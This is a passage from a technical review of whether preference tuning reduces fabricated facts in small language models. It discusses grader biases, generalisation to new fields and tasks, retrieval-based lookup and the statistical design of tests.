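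The fivefold fall in Qwen3-8B's error rate calls for particular caution. Before training, the grader rated almost half of the model's answers to the held-out prompts as unhelpful, but only 4% of its answers to AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests. Its factuality failure rates were 42.4% on the held-out prompts and 1.7% on AlpacaEval. Something about the held-out prompts, or about how the researchers ran the model on them, may have spoiled many of its answers. Training could have fixed that problem without improving the model's recall of facts.

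### Model size and the quality of the pairs

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used a grader that had less connection with the training data. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to summarise news articles. The chosen answers were reference summaries. For the rejected ones, they had a language model replace names and figures with false values and then reword some sentences to add unsupported material. GPT-4o split each new summary into statements and checked them against the article. The table gives the share of statements that the article supported:

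| Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 72% and 73% for the first two entries in the top row.)

Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most. It beat supervised fine-tuning by two points at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the two larger ones. But the smallest model's DPO score has a standard deviation of four points, so its gain may be noise. The larger models also had few errors left to remove, and the benefit does not shrink with size when measured as a proportion of each model's errors. DPO cut the share of unsupported statements by about an eighth in the smallest model, from 26% to 23%, and by a fifth in the largest, from 5% to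 4%.

They also varied the rejected answers for the smallest model. Changing only names and figures gave a score of 71%. Also adding unsupported material to one sentence raised the score to 77%, but adding it to at least half the sentences gave 71%. Using three rejected answers for each chosen one, rather than one, gave 73–74%. These results fit the idea that rejected answers should stay close to the chosen ones, but the differences are not much larger than the standard deviation.

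Their check of the grader, on 836 summaries that people had already labelled, is more informative than a correlation. The average score was 97% for the 651 summaries without a hallucination and 81% for the 185 with one. The two groups overlap, since a quarter of the summaries with a hallucination scored 88% or more, but the grader clearly responds to real errors.

An average can also make a model seem more usable than it is. After training, 76 of 100 test summaries from the smallest model still scored below 90%, as did 52 from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31 from the 3-billion-parameter model.

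### Eight more correct answers in fault diagnosis

The evidence from a model built for one field is thinner. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues describe DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model for industrial fault diagnosis that they developed on vehicle repair. They continued pretraining Llama 3.2 on 206 million tokens of automotive text, fine-tuned it on about 72,000 examples and then applied DPO. DPO raised accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% on 876 multiple-choice questions modelled on a certification exam for mechanics.

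Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that preference tuning adds value, but the gain is only eight questions. The strength of that evidence depends on how many answers changed. If 24 answers became right and 16 became wrong, tossing a coin for each of those 40 would produce a gap of at least eight about 27% of the time. The DPO stage also used 144 of the 309 GPU-hours for the three training stages.

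One would expect a small gain from these pairs, because they came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and so corrected few if any mistakes about vehicles. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the stage with automotive pairs. Their test also doesn't measure fabrication, because the model picks one of four options. When they reworded the questions so that the model had to write out its answer, the final model's accuracy fell to 38.3%. They give no comparable figure for the model before DPO.

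### Unlearning a habit

Preference tuning can fix a bad habit more easily than a missing fact. Many models can write commands to call tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a search engine, but they sometimes call a tool they don't have. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a model with 30 billion parameters, describes using DPO to reduce this fault. The prompt lists the available tools, so the model needs no new knowledge to stop. It only has to check the list and answer without a tool if none fits, whichever tool is missing.

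Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) show in *The Reasoning Trap* how strongly training affects this tendency. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with one particular tool from a set of 296, and then withheld that tool. With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning and then using tools, it did so in 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%.

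DPO substantially reduced the invented calls but also made the model much worse at its tasks. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their experiments can't establish that. Their benchmark makes such a trade-off easy to miss because every request in it is impossible to fulfil, so a model that never called any tool would get a perfect score. A developer therefore also needs to test the model on requests for which the right tool is available.

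### How a rate can fall without better knowledge

A similar gap exists in tests of factual answers. Suppose that before training a model gives a wrong CVE number for Log4Shell. Training could make any of these changes without teaching it the right one:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Log4Shell is CVE-2021-49117, a serious flaw in a Java logging library." |
| Shorter answer | "It is a software flaw." |
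| Omitted detail | "Log4Shell is a serious flaw in a Java logging library." |
| Hedging | "Log4Shell appears to be CVE-2021-49117." |
| Refusal | "I can't give the number." |

A grader that counts only false statements would count every change except hedging as an improvement, and some graders are more lenient towards hedging too. The refusal is the most useful of the four changed answers because it tells the user to look elsewhere. The hedged answer still sends the user to the wrong record.

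Lin and colleagues documented shorter answers and lost details in 2024 with Llama-2 70B, a model well above the small range. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with three sets of preference pairs: one chosen for factuality, one for following instructions well, and both together. The win rate is the share of general requests on which a GPT-4-based judge preferred the model's answer to that of the model trained only to follow instructions:

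| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 1,221 | 27.1% |
| With factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 1,166 | 40.8% |
| With instruction pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 1,494 | 50.0% |
| With both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 1,395 | 51.7% |

Training on the factuality pairs removed 2.9 wrong facts per biography, but also 1.3 correct ones. On other requests that called for facts, however, the same training cut wrong facts from 29.0 to 19.0 and slightly increased correct ones, from 16.7 to 17.5.

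Training on factuality alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, although Lin and colleagues describe it as harmful to instruction-following. Adding the instruction pairs produced a larger gain, to 51.7%, but the model then made more errors per biography than it had before any preference tuning.

Hedging is harder to notice because the answer keeps all its details. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in models that describe images. They took 96 answers and changed only the style, for instance by turning "there is" into "there appears to be" and adding a sentence of filler. Three recent commercial models graded both versions, and each scored the restyled answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. Each also marked one to three fewer answers as hallucinated, although the claims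 about the image were the same.

This bias can pass from the judge into the training data and then into the model. In a public collection of preferences rated by GPT-4V, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. After DPO on such pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before. On one test, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Liang and colleagues did not adjust these last figures for length, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

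The training reduced hallucinations rather than only adding hedges. AMBER is a test that compares answers with a list of the objects in each image and needs no judge. On this test, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 35.6% to 32.7%, while the share of real objects the model mentioned rose from 51.8% to 54.3%. A developer could not have told from a judge's scores alone how much of the improvement was real.

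Liang and colleagues' own method of labelling pairs avoids the preference for hedging. It measures how closely the model's internal features for an answer match its features for the image. DPO on these pairs cut the share of AMBER answers with a hallucination to 17.2%, but the model mentioned only 48.0% of the real objects. The candidate answers came from 12 models, and the preferred answer was the shorter one in 76% of the pairs, so LLaVA partly learned to describe less. When LLaVA wrote both answers itself, they were closer in length. The share of answers with a hallucination then fell less, to 23.8%, but the share of real objects mentioned was 51.0%, almost its original level.

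### Four checks

The first check is to count correct details as well as wrong ones, before and after training. As in the baseline, each kind of detail needs its own count, because in a combined count general descriptions could make up for missing CVE numbers. A hedged number should count as an answer, since a wrong number is just as wrong when the model writes "appears to be CVE-2021-49117" as when it states the number plainly.

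The second is to compare the models at an equal answer rate. In this made-up example, training seems to have taught the model which answers to withhold:

| 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| After training | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Before training, with the 40 least confident answers withheld | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The share of wrong answers among those given fell from 67% to 50%. But the last row shows that the untrained model could have done almost as well by withholding answers below a confidence cut-off. The developer can measure the model's confidence by the probability it gives to the digits, or by how often it repeats the same number when asked several times. Without this comparison, the developer may credit training with an improvement that a few lines of code could achieve.

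For longer answers, the equivalent check is to compare models that mention the same amount of correct material. Liang and colleagues selected 442 images for which two trained versions of LLaVA had named exactly the same real objects. The version trained with their labels hallucinated in 15.8% of its answers, compared with 31.7% for the version trained with labels from a judge. The advantage on these images therefore can't come from naming fewer real objects.

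The third check is to use a grader that was not used to make the training pairs. For an identifier or a dose, this can be a program that checks it against the registry or the source text. If a language model has to grade, the developer should first test it with planted errors. Liang and colleagues replaced one object in each of more than 2,000 correct image captions. A judge model preferred the correct caption in only 79–82% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A security team could change one digit in each of several hundred correct advisories. It could also add hedges to others to see whether their scores rise.

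Finally, experts in the field should read a sample of answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample should include answers that the grader passed, because checking only flagged answers would not reveal errors the grader missed. If experts find no errors in 100 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find 20, it probably lies between 13% and 29%. A hundred answers from each model could therefore confirm a fall as large as the one reported for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but not an improvement of a few percentage points.

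## Does the reduction hold outside the training data?

The reduction in fabricated facts may apply only to prompts that resemble the training pairs. A security team that trains a model on last year's advisories, for example, will use it on new flaws and products, and staff will phrase questions in ways the training data didn't cover.

Suppose the team builds its preference pairs from advisories and CVE numbers. Its later prompts could differ from the training data in these ways, ordered roughly from mild to severe:

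| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Which CVE number does this flaw have?" becomes "What's the CVE for this one?" |
| Items | Flaws that appear in no training pair |
| Type of identifier | Names of software packages instead of CVE numbers |
| Field | Doses in clinical guidelines, with the same instruction to extract exact details |
| Task | Free-form explanations, or questions with a false premise |
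| Time | Flaws registered after training ended |

How severe the last change is depends on whether the model has a source. If the prompt includes the advisory, a flaw registered yesterday is like any other new item. In a closed-book test, the model can't know the flaw's number, so the best it can do is abstain every time.

Even for older flaws, the only things that can carry over to new items are habits such as copying from the source more carefully, retrieving stored numbers more reliably, or abstaining.

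### Training on biographies, testing on other questions

The most detailed negative evidence comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They wanted the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to write more accurate biographies of famous people. Like Tian and colleagues, they ranked and paired each model's own biographies by the share of supported claims, here measured with FactScore. They then trained each model on its roughly 2,700 pairs, separately with DPO and four of its variants.

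One test set stayed close to the training data and asked for biographies of 44 people. The other three changed the task:

- 100 open-ended requests, for instance to explain what a certain company does
- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize)
- 946 short questions, such as which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child

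The table shows the average score over the five training methods, in percent, and the range of changes in points:

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies | 82.1 | 86.5 | +0.8 to +7.0 |
| Llama 2, open-ended | 60.4 | 62.5 | +0.9 to +3.9 |
| Llama 2, false premises | 23.0 | 37.5 | +11.5 to +21.0 |
| Llama 2, short questions | 68.1 | 64.6 | −7.2 to −0.7 |
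| Llama 3, biographies | 86.4 | 88.4 | −3.6 to +5.6 |
| Llama 3, open-ended | 69.1 | 70.4 | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Llama 3, false premises | 82.9 | 63.0 | −35.7 to +2.9 |
| Llama 3, short questions | 74.3 | 67.7 | −18.1 to −0.3 |

Accuracy on the short questions, the test closest to asking for a CVE number from memory, fell in all ten training runs. The false-premise results are also relevant, because a request for an advisory on a fake CVE number has a false premise. Llama 2 got better at detecting false premises, but Llama 3, which started out much better, got worse with four of the five methods.

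After training with one variant of DPO, Llama 3's false-premise score fell by about 36 points, from 82.9% to 47.3%. Its average over all four tests, including biographies, fell by 8.47%. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly give this second figure as the largest fall on unfamiliar material.

The evidence that training helped with biographies is weaker than it looks, because the test covered only 44 people. Each biography contained about 33 claims, or roughly 1,500 in total, but these are far from independent, since a model that knows a person well tends to get many claims about that person right. If scores for individual people had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average across 44 people would be about 4.4 points either way, which is as large as Llama 2's average gain on biographies. The losses on short questions and false premises were measured on much larger samples.

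### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor results. Training may have barely changed how the models answer other kinds of prompt ("under-alignment"), or the models may have learned something irrelevant from the biographies, such as vague praise, and carried it over to other answers ("over-alignment").

To decide between these, Yuan and colleagues had a trained model write an answer, then fed the same text to the untrained model one token at a time. At each position, they checked whether the untrained model would have ranked the chosen token lower. These shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended answers. They conclude that the main problem is that training changes the open-ended answers too little.

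This fits the small gains on open-ended requests, but it can't explain Llama 3's losses of up to 36 points, since a model that barely changes should keep roughly its old score. The researchers counted shifted tokens only for Llama 2, and only on biographies and open-ended requests, where its scores rose. They didn't examine the false-premise answers that got worse. The count could also miss an important change, because a single early word can decide whether an answer accepts or rejects the premise.

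### Adding pairs about single facts

Their remedy assumes that a whole biography contains too many facts for the model to learn which one was wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to split the biographies into sentences with one fact each. They then repeatedly asked the model whether each sentence was true or false, and kept the facts it judged correctly only some of the time. Each resulting pair has the true-or-false question as the prompt, the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the wrong verdict as the rejected answer. They added 2,063 of these pairs to the biography pairs.

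For comparison, they instead added pairs made from quiz questions about famous people in the training data, again using facts that the model sometimes got right. The table shows the average change from the untrained model, in points:

| Model and test | Biography pairs only | With true-or-false pairs | With quiz pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, open-ended | +2.1 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| Llama 2, false premises | +14.5 | +12.9 | 0.0 |
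| Llama 2, short questions | −3.4 | +0.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3, open-ended | +1.3 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3, false premises | −19.9 | +1.8 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3, short questions | −6.6 | +2.3 | +5.9 |

(Some entries for Llama 3 in the original results repeat those of another run to the last digit, so a few are probably copying errors.)

The true-or-false pairs reversed most of the damage. Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 3.45% across all the tests, which roughly matches the improvement on the untrained models. More than half of the gain comes from the false-premise questions. On short questions, the models finished only about 1 point above their starting scores.

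The quiz pairs worked better for short questions, but Llama 3 then accepted even more false premises. Each set of pairs may have helped mainly with tests that resembled it. Quiz pairs reward the model for answering the question, while true-or-false pairs reward it for judging a claim, which it must also do to reject a false premise. If so, a security team should include pairs for each kind of request it expects, with some in which the preferred answer rejects a fake CVE number.

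As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama 2's accuracy on short questions fell sharply, and its scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off. Pairs with a larger difference in accuracy weren't reliably better. On the unfamiliar tests, the best pairs differed by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### From regulations to finance and medicine

The clearest positive evidence on domain-critical facts comes from Liu and colleagues. They took Qwen2.5-7B models trained only on regulatory documents and tested them on company filings to the US securities regulator and on clinical guidelines. The table gives the Detail Error Rate:

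| Training on regulations | Regulations | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

DetailDPO lowered the error rate by 17 points on regulations, 11 on financial documents and 10 on medical ones. About 60% of the improvement therefore carried over to the other two fields.

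The task stayed the same in the two new domains, and the documents in the prompt contained the right values. A model that has learned to take a limit from the source rather than the question can do the same with a dose or a revenue figure. It may also have learned to fill in every field of the required output, since an omitted condition counts as an error. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the scores in both domains, which is consistent with either explanation.

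Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of one-detail pairs over ordinary DPO also carries over to finance and medicine. The difference is 3 points in each field, but they don't report how many financial or medical details they tested. Even if every detail were independent, they would need about 1,200 in each field for a 95% interval that excludes zero. They also don't break these results down by type of error, so the gain in medicine may not extend to doses.

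### From many topics to biographies

Gu and colleagues tested transfer without a source text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with Mask-DPO on questions about 2,682 topics, such as what a hei-tiki (a Māori pendant) is, and then asked for biographies of 183 people. FactScore, which played no part in building the Mask-DPO pairs, graded the results. The table also includes the method of Tian and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues applied to the same model:

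| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong claims but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Writing less explains only part of the reduction in wrong claims. If the model had removed claims at random until 12.2 correct ones remained, about 22.8 wrong ones would have remained too. Tian and colleagues' method may still be better for a reader who wants as much correct information as possible.

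This result may be partly due to the variety of training topics, which mattered more than the number of questions. Gu and colleagues also tested whether training topics help more when they are close to the test topics. They represented each topic by the numbers in the model's last layer, split the training topics into the half nearest the test topics and the half farthest from them, and trained a separate model on each half.

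The model trained on near topics scored 73.4% on the original test, and the one trained on far topics scored 68.9%. Models trained on two random halves differed by about half a point. When another model supplied the measure of distance, the gap between near and far topics was 0.9 points or less, so closeness seems to depend on how the model itself represents the topics. But the untrained model scored 49.2%, so even training on far topics produced most of the improvement.

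Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model's knowledge as well as its choice of answers. As evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. The untrained model reached 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, so extra attempts didn't close the gap.

This is weak evidence of better knowledge because the grader counts sentences without any facts as correct. In the published example, the trained model's answer about the hei-tiki ends with a sentence expressing hope that the explanation helps. A model can raise its score by writing more such sentences, without getting more facts right. The comparison of near and far topics used the same grader, so the biography test is more trustworthy than either result.

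### Common misconceptions and general requests

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They used only the largest of their seven models, Qwen2.5-14B. When it had to pick the one true answer from a list, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on factual answers | 39.3% |
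| Ordinary DPO | 47.2% |
| F-DPO | 58.5% |

With 500 questions, the 95% interval for F-DPO's gain is roughly 2 to 15 points. Ordinary DPO's fall of 2.8 points could be due to chance. Both calculations treat the answers before and after training as independent samples, which probably makes the intervals too wide.

The gain shows that F-DPO can help on a new task, but this task is favourable because the true answer is on the list and misconceptions, unlike invented CVE numbers, tend to recur.

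F-DPO helped much less on the general requests in AlpacaEval. Averaged over the seven models, the share of answers that failed the factuality test fell from 22.0% to 11.6% on held-out prompts from the training collection, but only from 3.5% to 3.1% on AlpacaEval. Three models got slightly worse on AlpacaEval, including Qwen3-8B, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after a fivefold reduction on the held-out prompts. The low starting rates on AlpacaEval left little room for improvement, but a large reduction on one collection of prompts is still weak evidence of a reduction on another.

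### Translation into new languages

The largest reduction outside the training data comes from machine translation. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) started with ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. They had it translate 27 million English sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and used a detector to flag translations whose meaning was far from the original.

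These flagged translations became the rejected answers. For each one, the model wrote 40 alternatives, and a program chose the alternative closest in meaning to the English sentence. If it passed the detector, it became the chosen answer. This gave about 16,600 pairs. The researchers trained the model on them, together with pairs for general translation quality, and tested it on about half a million other sentences:

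| Target language | Flagged before | Flagged after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five training languages, average | 0.127% | 0.005% | 96% |
| Spanish | 0.164% | 0.007% | 96% |
| Italian | 0.256% | 0.007% | 97% |
| French | 0.399% | 0.077% | 81% |
| Three new languages, average | 0.273% | 0.030% | 89% |

The training pairs contained no Spanish, Italian or French, but the model probably had to unlearn much the same behaviour in every language. Between 58% and 86% of the flagged translations into the training languages repeated the same words in a loop. A model can learn to stop looping without learning any new facts, much as it can learn not to call missing tools.

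Tang and colleagues used the same detector to choose the preference pairs and to grade the test. A separate check for repeated phrases confirmed that the model had improved on the training languages. But the reduction is smaller when the detector is set to catch milder errors. At the most sensitive setting they tried, the reduction averaged 75% for the training languages and was only 44% for German.

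The detector could miss a wrong detail. A translation that changes 70 MPa to 75 MPa is still very close in meaning to the English sentence. The 89% figure therefore shows that preference tuning can remove a gross fault in new languages, but not that numbers in the translations became more accurate.

### Do the studies conflict?

Most of these results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Liu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues kept the task the same and supplied the source text, while Yuan and colleagues changed the task and supplied no source. The difference in results is consistent with the idea that habits learned for reading a source transfer more easily than recall of facts, but the change of task could also explain it. To tell which explanation is right, a developer would have to train on one set of preference pairs and test the same facts with and without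 the source.

Gu and colleagues' success with biographies shows that transfer doesn't always require a source. They trained on thousands of topics and tested only on biographies, while Yuan and colleagues trained on one kind of request and tested on several others. The broader training may explain Gu and colleagues' better result. Mask-DPO may also work better than ordinary DPO, or writing a biography may be close to answering an encyclopedia question.

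No one seems to have replicated Yuan and colleagues' experiment on newer small models in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which retested FactGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with shorter training. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other long factual answers, about a tenth of the published gains. The shorter training may explain much of the shortfall.

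FactGRPO also teaches the model a particular answer format, which makes it easy to see how far the training generalises. The trained model used the format in 83% of biographies and 60% of the other long answers, but in only 6% of answers to SimpleQA and under 1% of those to TruthfulQA. This looks like the under-alignment that Yuan and colleagues describe. But the SimpleQA answers became almost five times as long as the untrained model's, so the training did change them, though not as intended.

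Studies of models' internal signals also give mixed results. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect fabrication from the activity of certain neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers worked less well outside the field they were trained on, which suggests that a fix may need to be specific to a field. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that similar detectors got worse when moved between English and Arabic, but for most models, moving them between two Arabic datasets improved detection on one of the datasets. Neither study shows how preference tuning itself would transfer.

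### The changes that remain untested

The table places the main preference-tuning results by what changed and whether the model had a source. It counts a new language as a new field:

| What changes | Source text supplied | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Untested | Untested |
| Items | Liu and colleagues, Lakara and colleagues: fewer errors | Gu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues: mostly better |
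| Type of identifier | Untested | Untested |
| Field | Liu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues: fewer errors | Gu and colleagues: better on biographies |
| Task | Untested | Yuan and colleagues: mixed, worse on short questions; Chaduvula and colleagues: better on TruthfulQA |
| Time | Untested | Untested |

"Untested" means that no published experiment appears to isolate that change for preference tuning and exact facts. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, so those results also belong under new items. The main F-DPO results belong there too. Kumar and colleagues trained on general chat pairs and tested on vehicle repair, which changed both the field and the task, and found no clear gain.

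Developers can't assume that the reduction will hold when prompts are worded differently from the training data, though this should be the easiest change to handle. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five commercial models invent the names of software packages. The models invented 2.3–3.1% of the packages they mentioned when the prompts came from a programmers' forum, and 4.8–5.4% when a language model had written the prompts. The two sets of prompts may have differed in subject as well as wording.

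Generalising to a new type of identifier could be much harder. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In Python, the share of invented package names was 35.6% for the smaller model and 12.6% for the larger one. In Rust, the shares were 49.1% and 44.8%. The comparison involves model size, not preference tuning, but it shows that a large improvement on one registry can come with only a small one on another.

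The closest evidence on items created after training comes from *Predicting CVSS and CWE*, which withheld a year of CVE records, but that study used supervised fine-tuning and did not ask the model for identifiers. Abstention may transfer, since *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers.

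### Designing the test

The team should prepare a separate test set for each change it expects, and run the model from before preference tuning on all of them. Without that baseline, the team can't tell whether a low error rate in a new field comes from the tuning or from easier questions. The set of new flaws should include some registered after training, each tested once with the advisory in the prompt and once without.

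The test should also include identifiers that don't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar design for scholarly references, in which the questions have no correct reference, so any reference the model gives is fabricated. The invented identifiers need to be plausible. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 models accepted on average 94% of prompts about invented JavaScript packages, but only 14% of prompts that misspelled a real package's name.

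A model can appear to transfer what it learned to new topics because the test questions overlap with its training data. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and tested it on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Of the 540 training examples, 24 shared a template with the sports questions, so the paper repeated the training without them. The model still did well on sports, although its results varied more from run to run.

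Grading can also become less reliable in a new field. *HalluScan* (2026) set detection thresholds on scientific questions, where 93% of answers were hallucinated, and applied them to common-sense questions, where 2.5% were. Detection almost completely failed, with an F1 score of 0.06. A change in answer format can cause grading errors too. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a strict program couldn't read 13.2% of the answers after DPO, compared with 2.8% before, because the model had started to introduce its answers differently. A more flexible program failed on only 0.5%.

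The number of questions determines how much the test can show. If p₁ is the error rate before training, p₂ the rate after it and n the number of questions in each test, the 95% interval for the fall is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

For a fall from 20% to 10%, this gives:

| Questions | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 20 points |
| 400 | 5 to 15 points |
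| 1,000 | 7 to 13 points |

With 100 questions, the true reduction could be close to zero or twice the measured one. The simple formula for confidence intervals becomes unreliable when error rates are only a few percent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* uses Newcombe intervals, which are more reliable at low rates.

Asking both models the same questions usually narrows the confidence interval for the difference in their error rates. Suppose that on 400 questions, training corrects 50 errors and introduces 10, so the number of errors falls from 80 to 40. The error rate falls by 10 percentage points, and a 95% interval based on the 60 changed answers runs from about 6 to 14 points.

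Related questions widen the interval. If the 400 questions include five on each of 80 advisories, and answers about the same advisory have a correlation of 0.5, the set carries about as much information as 133 independent questions. The interval from the formula then becomes about 2 to 18 points.

Showing that a reduction is smaller in a new field takes more test questions than showing that errors fell there at all. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10% on familiar material and from 20% to 15% in the new field. With 400 questions in each test, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference between the two falls runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the reduction may be just as large in the new field. A team would need about 830 questions in each test to rule that out.

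## When the model cannot know the answer

Preference tuning does not reliably supply a fact the model never stored. The software around the model can look the fact up or calculate it from other details. Otherwise the model should decline to give it.

### Looking the fact up

The usual way to supply missing facts is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The search typically compares meanings, so it can return a passage about a similar but wrong item. When the question contains a unique key, such as a drug code, looking up that key with an ordinary database query avoids this problem.

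Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested such a query at a Chinese teaching hospital. They ran Qwen3-14B on the hospital's own server and had it review 213 prescriptions. For each drug code, the software found the package insert and put its text on uses, doses, interactions and other precautions into the prompt. Senior pharmacists then judged whether the problems that the model reported contradicted the inserts or established clinical guidance:

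| Prescriptions with a false statement | From memory | With package inserts |
|---|---|---|
| About doses or uses | 26 | 2 |
| About drug interactions | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 42 (19.7%) | 10 (4.7%) |

The inserts removed almost all the errors about doses and uses, which the model could check against the text for a single drug. They only halved the number of invented interactions, which the model could check only by combining the texts for several drugs. The true error rates are probably higher, because the pharmacists did not check the model's reasons for passing a prescription.

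The database covered every drug in the test, so the study doesn't show what happens when a lookup fails. The system is designed to flag an unmatched drug for manual review, which is safer than letting the model answer from memory without warning.

Lookup is harder when the text describes something without giving its key. Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, had a 27-billion-parameter model extract diagnoses, drugs and procedures from synthetic German discharge letters and write a code for each. A search then found the ten codes closest in meaning, and a 4-billion-parameter model picked one. The F1 score, which combines missed and wrong codes, changed as follows:

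| Type of code | Before lookup | After lookup | Without lookup, in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Drug | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Procedure | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The starting scores in the last column make the size of the gain uncertain. If those scores are right, lookup helped only slightly with diagnoses and made the drug codes slightly worse. If no candidate was a close match, the system kept the code the larger model had written. This avoids replacing a good code with a bad one, but it relies on the model's memory where the registry helps least.

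Lookup mainly prevents codes that don't exist. Without it, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave the wrong identifier for 62 of 63 medical signs in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, and 26 of the identifiers it gave were not in the catalogue. With search results in the prompt, most models in *Large language models as medical code selectors* almost never gave an invalid code, but they rarely declined to choose one, and some picked a code even for unintelligible input. Valid codes for the wrong concept, which are harder to catch, were about as common as nonexistent codes in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*.

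Even when the prompt contains the right passage, a small model can misread it, or answer wrongly when it would have been correct without the passage, as happened in Pandey's tests. The second kind of error was due more to the presence of extra text than to its quality, so it may help to retrieve documents only when the model is unsure.

The registry can be wrong or incomplete too. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2024-25618, that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels as missing authentication, although the software does authenticate the user. A perfect lookup would copy this mistake. Since April 2026, the NVD has added severity scores and weakness types only to high-priority flaws, so a query for many new ones finds neither.

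Lookup gives the model the right text from a database that can be corrected with one edit. Preference tuning can help the model read that text, as DetailDPO did with regulations. No study cited here compares the two on the same facts. Training the model to memorise the registry is less dependable than either. According to *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, a model may learn a code late or never, or forget it later.

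### Calculating the value

Some details follow from others by a fixed rule, which a program can apply without error. For example, to rate the severity of a software flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst rates eight components, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. A formula then turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low severity, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and above 8.9 critical.

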